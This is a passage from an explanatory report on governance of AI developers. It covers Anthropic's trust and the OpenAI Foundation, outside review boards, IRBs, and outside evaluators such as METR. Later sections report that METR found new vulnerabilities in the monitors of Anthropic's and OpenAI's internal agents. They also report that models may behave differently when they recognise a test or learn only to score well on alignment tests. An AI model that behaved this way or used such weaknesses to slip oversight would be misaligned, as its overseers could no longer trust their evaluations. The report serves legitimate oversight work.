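The nominating committee has to object first, so its membership matters. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to keep executives off such committees. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, where she can help challenge the trust's choices. How much this matters depends on whether the other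 members would side with her.

Removing the trust altogether is much harder. Ten years after the flotation, the founders may choose to give up their control if they still have it. According to 凤凰网, the trust then continues until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it withdraws with the board's approval. Reuters reports that once the founders' special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile investor would usually need to win elections in two different years to replace most of the shareholder-elected directors.

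The trust also needs to hear about important decisions in time to act. Anthropic's charter from before the flotation required the company to notify the trust in advance of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of most of the company's shares. Loops presumes that the notice was meant to let the trust intervene through its directors. The examples loops gives do not include an ordinary product launch.

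### The trustees

Anthropic's filing describes the trustees as people with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Four people held the trust's five seats in late October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at GiveWell, which rates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security, and was a foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain.
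- Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize in economics.
- Christopher Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported in October, is a physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

None of them became known for work on AI safety, although AI safety comes first on Anthropic's list. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concludes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

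There is a case for appointing generalists as trustees. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it said the trustees were chosen for a wide range of expertise, and Daniela Amodei said he would help the company respond to AI's effects on workers and economies. Those effects are part of the trust's concern for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust's main job is to pick good directors, and a former central banker has experience making unpopular decisions under pressure.

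But the trustees also have to judge whether those directors are overseeing safety well, which takes somebody who would notice when a reassuring briefing leaves out an important test. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan comes from an industry with strict rules for testing its products, but neither man is an AI safety specialist. OpenAI's nonprofit now has one, Paul Christiano. Anthropic's trust could answer much of the criticism by appointing a similar specialist, either as a trustee or to the company's board, since each has a vacant seat.

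### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the trust and the company's management in open conflict. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's November 2023 crisis, when the nonprofit's board had full legal control over the company and tried to use it.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Neither investors nor employees had a vote. But most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that he was coming back. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, but Adam D'Angelo stayed.

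The board's legal right to dismiss Altman did not help it much. OpenAI's value came largely from a few hundred people who could work elsewhere and from the money investors were willing to provide. If the directors had refused to back down, they might have kept control of a company with hardly any staff.

Altman's dismissal in 2023 was an imperfect test of whether directors can stop a dangerous model. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than worries about AI safety, had led to it. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors later testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Altman had misled them. At the time, however, the board gave employees only a vague explanation, and they had little reason to take its side. A board with test results showing a specific danger might keep more of its staff.

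Anthropic's employee vote gives employees a formal way to apply this kind of pressure. Those who disagree with the trust over a designated director may be able to outvote it instead of threatening to resign. They could also side with the trust against the founders, which is plausible because many of them joined Anthropic for its stated concern for safety. If they lose the vote, they could still threaten to resign.

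### What the OpenAI Foundation controls now

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake in the company and the power to appoint and remove every director. This gives the Foundation more power over the board than the Anthropic trust has with four of seven seats. The Foundation does not need to keep a group of directors voting together, because it could in principle replace the whole board.

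Its weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members, whereas none of Anthropic's trustees is a director of Anthropic. If the company's directors approved a reckless release, most of the people who could remove them would be those same directors. They could still change their minds or dismiss the chief executive, but the second board would add little independent judgment.

Anthropic's trustees hold no equity, and the Class T share pays nothing, so they lose no money if a model is delayed. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth, by contrast, depends on the company's value. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at Loyola Law School and UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that directors who sit on both boards will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still prefers the settlement to earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants and had little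 control over the business.

### How well appointment protects the mission

Both arrangements give good protection against outside investors. An investor who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still lose any ordinary vote on which the founders agreed. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* said one purpose of the founders' extra votes was to insulate against investor pressure. The law also lets a public benefit corporation's directors put safety ahead of some profit without fear that shareholders will successfully sue them.

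Commercial pressure also comes from inside the company. Anthropic's founders have a large stake in its success, and employees often own shares too. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. Managers who believe this have a strong reason to move fast even if no shareholder complains. The trust exists partly to restrain them, so the possible coalition of founders and employees is a more serious threat to it than anything public investors could do.

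Trustees also elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. The founders helped to choose the first trustees. Frazier calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Short terms make it easy to drop weak trustees, but also inconvenient ones. The membership can change quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined, and he was not among the four trustees listed in October.

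Self-selecting guardians can also be too independent. Law professor Jesse Fried and his co-authors call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk" and warn that such guardians can harm investors and even the cause they are supposed to protect. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. According to Fortune, Fried thinks OpenAI's restructuring leaves this problem unsolved. Anthropic's employee vote and the 85% rule offer some protection against misguided trustees, but the employee vote could also help management resist trustees who are right.

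Even good trustees depend heavily on what the company tells them. They can read outside work, such as the evaluation group METR's reviews of Anthropic, but the company decides what most outsiders may see. The public knows little about what the trustees have asked or learned. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish annually, ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust. That gives the trustees a regular chance to disagree in public, though in the company's own report.

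If the trustees left a board seat empty for a year, or kept re-electing one another without asking hard questions, it is not clear who outside Anthropic could make them do better. California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court over the promises it made when it restructured, but no public official is known to have a similar agreement with Anthropic. Delaware law lets some shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the interests it is supposed to serve. Members of the public, whom the trustees are supposed to protect, cannot sue on those grounds and could do little except complain.

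## Independent review boards made up of outsiders

The members of an outside review board work for neither the developer nor its owners, and they examine particular products, plans or decisions. Most have jobs elsewhere and meet a few times a year. They usually have no say in who runs the developer, unlike Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation, which exert influence by choosing those people.

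Boards of this kind at DeepMind Health, Google and Axon have all closed. Meta's Oversight Board still operates and is funded until 2028. A much older kind of board reviews medical research on human subjects, and in most cases the research cannot legally start without the board's approval. None of the company boards had that power over a product.

### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) breaks the design of a board into choices about its responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision rules and resources. A company could ask its board to advise the directors, review model releases and research papers, help with risk assessments, check how the company manages risk, interpret its ethics principles, or hear from whistleblowers. A part-time board can judge whether a project breaks a principle, but it will struggle to review a whole system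 of risk management. If it does that review badly, other teams may check less carefully because they are relying on the board.

Legal form largely determines a board's power. Managers can abolish a board that is part of the company. An outside board can be a separate legal entity with a contract that makes its decisions binding. Even then, it cannot force the company to obey, and the worst legal consequence of disobeying is liability for breach of contract. A developer that expected to earn billions from a new model might break the contract and pay the damages.

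Schuett and colleagues prefer to have a special committee choose the board's first members, who then choose their own successors. Members should be removable only for special reasons, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for their decisions. Procedural rules matter too. For example, if only the company can call an emergency meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency that the company would rather ignore.

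A review board needs money and information. A company has less leverage over the board if it provides funding through a trust several years in advance than if it pays the board every year. Information is harder to secure, because a company can delay it, withhold it or bury the important part in a long document. Schuett and colleagues suggest that boards cross-check what managers tell them against other sources, such as internal auditors.

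The four company boards made quite different choices:

| Board | Members | Who chose the first members | Planned meetings | Strongest formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | 9 | DeepMind | Four a year | Investigate and publish |
| Google's council | 8 | Google | Four a year | Advise and publish a summary |
| Axon's ethics board | 12 | Axon's directors | Two a year | Advise and publish reports |
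| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 in 2023 | A formation committee | One a year for the full board, plus committees | Overturn Meta's decisions on posts |

### DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016 to 2019

In February 2016, DeepMind, a British AI company that Google had bought in 2014, announced its health unit together with a panel to scrutinise it. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to patients with sudden kidney damage. The reviewers had unusual freedom. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), they signed no non-disclosure agreements and could hire any expert at DeepMind's expense. The company's only condition was that they publish an annual report.

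For their first report, in July 2017, DeepMind Health's outside reviewers commissioned a security audit and a legal opinion on how the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had shared patient data with DeepMind. The day before the report came out, the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. DeepMind Health dealt with the minor security flaws that the audit had found, published later contracts with hospitals and put far more effort into consulting patients. The reviewers were not solely responsible for these changes, since a regulator and the press were also pressing for them.

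The reviewers had less success with questions about Google. In their 2018 report, they complained of a "very notable gap" in what DeepMind Health told the public about its parent company, a gap they had also pointed out the year before. Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018) reported that they also wanted a clearer account of how the unit made its money.

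The panel's terms became slightly more restrictive in 2018. DeepMind asked for at least five working days' notice of anything the reviewers published outside the annual report, and its head of applied AI would make the final decision on new appointments. The reviewers agreed to both changes.

Google then absorbed the health unit. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent* reported the explanation that the panel had been a governance structure for a British entity and no longer suited a global one. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reported that some reviewers had already questioned their access to information, the weight of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. Although the panel could criticise the unit's relationship with Google, it had no power over the takeover that ended its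 work.

### Google's one-week council, 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and closed it a week later. The eight members were supposed to meet four times a year, discuss Google's AI work and publish a summary. Google employees petitioned for the removal of two controversial members. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council.

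Schuett and colleagues treat this as a failure in how the members were chosen, and a committee with time to consult staff might have avoided it. The case also shows how vulnerable an advisory board is to public anger. The employees' campaign got rid of a board that had not yet reviewed anything, but it did not stop any product. No contract or law required Google to appoint another board.

### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

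Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that was purely advisory but better supported than most. Members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and the Policing Project at New York University's law school did research and drafted reports for them. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with several results, including Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

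In spring 2022, Axon proposed a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, for use only where a police officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against it. Because Axon was free to go ahead anyway, the members also worked out what controls a responsible trial would need.

On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, with AI-powered surveillance to activate them. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, later said he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required". The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that nine of the 12 members resigned within a week. One of them was Miles Brundage, who later led the work on frontier AI auditing that proposed the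 four assurance levels.

Axon halted its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). In late 2022 it announced a replacement board, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products. Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

### Meta's Oversight Board

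Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, reviews the company's decisions to remove or leave up content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It has no authority over the release of Meta's AI models; the company's own leaders make those decisions. The board is relevant here because it is the only one of the four company boards whose decisions bind the company, and because many of its recent cases concern AI-made videos.

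Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust whose trustees it appoints. The trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues put the board's annual budget at $20 million.

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, whether they come from a full or a rapid review, but it can reject the board's recommendations about its rules. In September 2026, the board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician that contained hate speech against refugees, so Meta has to take the video down. MediaPost's *Oversight Board* (2026) reported that the board also criticised Meta's protections against deepfakes in general, but Meta can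 decide whether to improve them.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations to Meta since 2021. It says that 74% of them have been implemented, are in progress, or cover things Meta reports it already does. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* simplifies this to say that Meta implemented about 75%, which is a much stronger claim.

By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, but a response can be a refusal. An appendix from Meta gives the status of 89 recommendations in the second half of that year:

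| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Complete | 21 |
| In progress | 49 |
| Long term | 17 |
| No further updates | 2 |

Meta can also act faster than the board can hear cases. In October 2026, the board's co-chairs issued a public statement about how Meta had handled content about Brazil's elections and the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). During an election campaign, even a binding order to restore an account may come too late to help its owner.

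The board's future is uncertain. Meta reduced its funding in 2026 and reportedly planned further cuts for the next two years, before promising another $13 million to keep it going through 2028. TechYes' *Meta gives oversight board 13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) cites a report by the newsletter Platformer that the new money does not necessarily change Meta's plans to stop paying after that. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money because it dislikes a ruling, but it can still let the whole board run out of money. Funding from other companies would reduce that risk, and the board has had early discussions with some, according to Particle News' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Plans 2026 Pilot*.

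### Influence, resignation and the power to make a company wait

Advice alone changed some decisions. DeepMind Health published contracts and Axon dropped a surveillance tool, though neither had to. Both boards had enough access to find problems early and were free to describe them in public. The companies probably also gave up little by making these changes. When they wanted something more valuable, such as a place inside Google or a response to school shootings that would make headlines, the boards could not make them wait. Axon had promised to consult its board first, but no one could enforce the promise.

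Meta's Oversight Board has an enforceable contract, and the board's own five-year review found that Meta had complied with its rulings on cases. But restoring or deleting one post is a small concession for Meta, and it is unclear whether a developer would comply as readily if an outside board blocked a model that had cost billions to train. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a release, but it consists of OpenAI's own directors.

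Defenders of advisory boards reply that publicity can substitute for a veto. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board can publish its advice or threaten to resign, and that employees and shareholders may then press the company on the same concerns. The former Axon members similarly argued that they had learned from serving on the board what police suppliers were planning, so they could warn lawmakers and the public.

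Axon is the best evidence for this view. The company announced its project despite the board's 8–4 vote against it, then halted it within days amid public criticism and the resignation of most of the board. The resignations were not the only pressure, but they showed the public that people who knew Axon's plans well could no longer defend them.

Resignation has limits, though. Members can resign only once, and the company then decides whether to replace them and with whom. Resigning also works best when outsiders can easily see what is wrong. Most people understand the objection to armed drones in schools, but few would know what to make of a resignation over how a developer had tested a model for biological weapons skills, particularly if a non-disclosure agreement kept the member from explaining it.

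### How a research review board approves a study

An institutional review board (IRB) can delay a study. In 1974, the US Congress required these boards for federally funded research on people, after the public learned that government researchers in the Tuskegee study had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires them for trials of the drugs and medical devices it regulates.

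Suppose a hospital wants to try a new heart drug on 200 patients. The lead researcher sends the board a detailed plan of the study, called a protocol, and the consent form that patients will sign. The board must have at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest may not take part in the review.

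For a risky study like this one, a majority of the members must meet, including at least one non-scientist. They ask whether the researchers have minimised the risks, whether they will choose patients fairly, and whether the consent form gives patients enough information to make a real choice. The board can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it. The hospital may enrol its first patient only after approval, and the board must review the study again at least once a year. For some studies with minimal risk, one experienced member can do the review alone.

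A study cannot start until an IRB approves it, whereas Axon could carry on if its board did nothing. An AI developer under similar rules would need its review board's approval before a dangerous training run or a release, and another review each year.

### Boards that sell their approval

The veto is less useful if researchers can choose a lenient board. Most IRBs belong to universities and hospitals, but commercial boards with no tie to the research institution have taken over much of the work. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, found that these independent boards reviewed 25% of research on new drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share.

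Independent boards are attractive partly because they are fast. Two of them told GAO that approval took about three weeks, while two boards at research institutions reported about 18. Independent boards also meet more often and can pay their members, and some people in the field praised their well-trained staff. But they earn money from the companies whose studies they judge, and several experts worried that a for-profit board would approve studies too readily to keep a client happy. Some of these firms also sell advice on designing trials, and their investors may own shares in the drug companies that run the trials.

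Some independent boards told GAO that they try to limit these conflicts, for example by barring members from owning shares in the business and keeping sales staff out of board meetings. University boards also have a conflict, because their employer wants the research grants. GAO did not show that commercial boards make worse decisions, and the experts' concern is plausible but unproven.

### The undercover test of 2009

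GAO had already tested the system with a fake medical device, supposedly designed to help women heal after surgery. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that its investigators also invented a company and a researcher with forged credentials. They sent a deliberately vague protocol to three real independent boards, chosen partly because they seemed to require little initial paperwork.

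Two of the boards asked such searching questions that the investigators gave up. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, but there were none. One of its employees called the plan "junk", and a member of the other board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board judged the device "probably very safe" and approved the study unanimously. It had believed a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, although a search of the agency's online database would have shown no clearance. ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified the board as Coast IRB, which later closed.

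The investigators also set up a fake review board, with a mailbox for an office and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The health department added the fake board to its public register and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company, which could then have applied for federal research money. Officials said they did not verify the information in these applications.

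Three boards are far too few to estimate how often boards carelessly approve plans. But the test showed that boards with the same legal powers could reach opposite conclusions about the same dangerous plan, and that a researcher needed approval from only one of them.

### Who inspects the review boards

By 2023, about 2,300 boards were reviewing research under federal rules, and two agencies inspected them. GAO found that the FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, each year reaching roughly 13% of the organisations it oversees. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections carried out about seven a year, reaching less than 1% of the boards it oversees. Its inspections were more thorough, but it didn't complete its first routine inspection of an independent board until 2022.

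Inspectors mostly check whether boards follow the rules, for example by keeping proper minutes. Only 4% of FDA inspections found problems serious enough for official action. That may mean most boards protect patients well, or only that they keep their paperwork in order. Neither agency had assessed how effectively the boards protect people, partly because there is no agreed way to measure it. GAO suggested several ways to do so, including mock protocols, a routine version of its own undercover test.

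The FDA later found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect in 2023 and 2024. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting all review boards that often would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times what the FDA can manage. In mid-2024, GAO still listed all four of its 2023 recommendations as open or only partly addressed.

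## What outside evaluators and auditors examine

A research review board mostly judges documents researchers have written. Outside evaluators and auditors of AI also gather their own evidence by testing models, reading internal records and interviewing staff. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI systems can do on their own and how dangerous that is. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

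*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly cite outside evaluation results to show governments and others that a model is safe enough to release. This claim draws on accounts by METR and by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body.

### From contract to publication

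An assessment starts with a decision about what to examine. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report, on misaligned models and on AI that automates research. A different section covered biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) calls the disclosure in its headline the most serious thing in the report. METR's two reviews don't cover those chats, but a customer who heard only that METR had reviewed the report could wrongly assume they do.

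The contract settles what the evaluators may see, what they must keep secret and who controls the final text. Developers usually negotiate these terms separately with each evaluator, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees them. AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Conrad Stosz and colleagues, is meant to set "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the features under evaluation. Charnock and colleagues think such standards could shorten negotiations, but note that AEF-1 does not specify when each kind of access is necessary. A developer and an evaluator could both accept the standard and still disagree about how much access is enough.

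To test a model, evaluators may need little more than an account and some computing time. For a wider audit, they read policies and logs and ask employees how things work in practice. Six METR employees now do this inside Anthropic, with company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The developer usually sees a draft of the review and can correct mistakes, but corrections can also obscure what the evaluators originally thought. METR handled this well when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, by publishing its original review alongside an updated one. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too crude, and that Anthropic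 had counted one missing answer as a "no". The updated review took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make, but METR told readers to rely on the original.

A developer may remove confidential details from an evaluator's report. In May 2026, METR published a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR sent each company a draft a week before publication to inform it, not to ask for its approval. METR decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and some vivid supporting details were removed without a note. Companies also had a "silent exit option", so readers would not know if another company had taken part and then dropped out.

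An assessment starts to go out of date once it is published. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They would combine regular deep reviews of slow-changing things, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. Current practice is slower. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's August report on 20 October and 5 November, but the reviews cover models that existed on 15 July. METR's *Updates* page shows that it had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in the meantime.

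### Testing a model and auditing a company

A test can show that a model is good at hacking, but not whether the developer has switched on its monitors, who receives their warnings, or whether an executive can overrule the safety team. These organisational questions mattered more in the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI was already measuring its agents' skill but had its monitors off.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company from one part of it. They think auditors should look at a developer's software, computing hardware and governance together. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots.

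METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a picture of the industry. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. At OpenAI, the evaluators also discovered that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI has since started to monitor all such runs for its most capable models, an improvement that a test of a finished model could hardly have produced.

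Auditing a company is harder when it has made few precise promises. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" goes beyond what the science supports. Companies rarely make structured, falsifiable claims about loss of control, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. An auditor can establish that a company monitors its agents, but there is no agreed standard for how much monitoring is enough.

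### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides; the findings mainly concern one system | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more private information and looks at the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
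| AAL-3 | Little, but a serious deception remains possible | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Nothing important; the auditor can rule out serious deception | Not yet |

Suppose a developer says it tests every new model before its employees use it. At AAL-1, an auditor could read the policy and test one model. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the policy with internal records and question the people who ran the tests. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure the developer was not hiding another model, which would probably mean accounting for everything its chips were doing.

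Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced companies to start testing methods for the top two levels. METR has acknowledged that its own work is far from those levels. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR said its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. When an evaluator vouches for a developer today, readers still have to assume that the developer was mostly honest.

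### What evaluators need to see

To rely less on trust, auditors need better access. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They propose three access levels, which describe what the evaluators get. These are easy to confuse with the assurance levels, which describe how much confidence the evaluators' conclusion deserves.

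| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the outputs ("black-box") | Minimal | Small updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | See some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words ("grey-box") | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | See all the internals and be able to retrain the model ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

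The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues believe these phrases correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively. On that interpretation, a developer could follow "best practice" while giving its evaluators only the model's outputs.

With access this limited, evaluators can easily miss a dangerous ability, because the safeguards on a public product may hide what the model can do. They can also overestimate a danger if they have no time to repeat a test that gave a surprising result. Evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though some other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days.

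Training records can help explain a good result. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or only taught it to score well on alignment tests. Someone who knew what the model had trained on would have a better chance of telling. Employees can explain which written rules people follow and which they ignore, if they feel free to talk. Speaking freely may be harder at OpenAI since the October dismissals.

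Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which weakens the evidence from behaviour alone. For this reason, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls for much fuller access than evaluators usually receive. At a minimum, Apollo wants evaluators to be able to read the model's unedited written reasoning, examine its internal activity, retrain it, and test versions with fewer safeguards.

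Apollo also proposes a rule of parity, under which outside evaluators would get access equivalent to what a developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. The rule is sensible because the developer has already shown that such access is possible and useful. It would do less good at a company whose own testing is poor, since outsiders would face the same limits. Apollo tests models for all the leading developers and would benefit from the rule, but that doesn't make its argument weaker.

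### Secrecy and security

Developers reply that some of this information is too dangerous or valuable to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes showing evaluators the sensitive material, including details of computing power and training, and letting them publish their reasoned conclusions.

Even private access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator could use a model's word probabilities to estimate its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Supervising visitors also takes up busy staff's time.

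Attackers can target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. It already had strict confidentiality rules, which METR (2026) described in February. It sorts information into six levels of secrecy, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename.

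These incidents are a good reason to be careful about where evaluators work, but not a strong reason to keep them out. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of every file opened and reading rooms on the company's premises, all of which other industries already use. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, evaluators similarly use the company's own equipment, so they need to take fewer secrets away with them. Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with, because even an evaluator with perfect security may want to publish something a rival could use.

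### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "very low". The Next Web reported that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August. The assessment covered models up to 15 July, including one called Model 2 that Anthropic did not plan to release.

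Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. It also argues that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining problems.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

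This difference matters because a safeguard may keep working as models improve, whereas a lack of ability does not last. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing these, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions.

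### METR's assessment of faster research

In November, METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company that uses AI to build better AI could improve its models faster than anyone can check them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on the company's benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and internal use of AI. METR's own description, included in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also lists scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

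Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The answer depends a good deal on the method:

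| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
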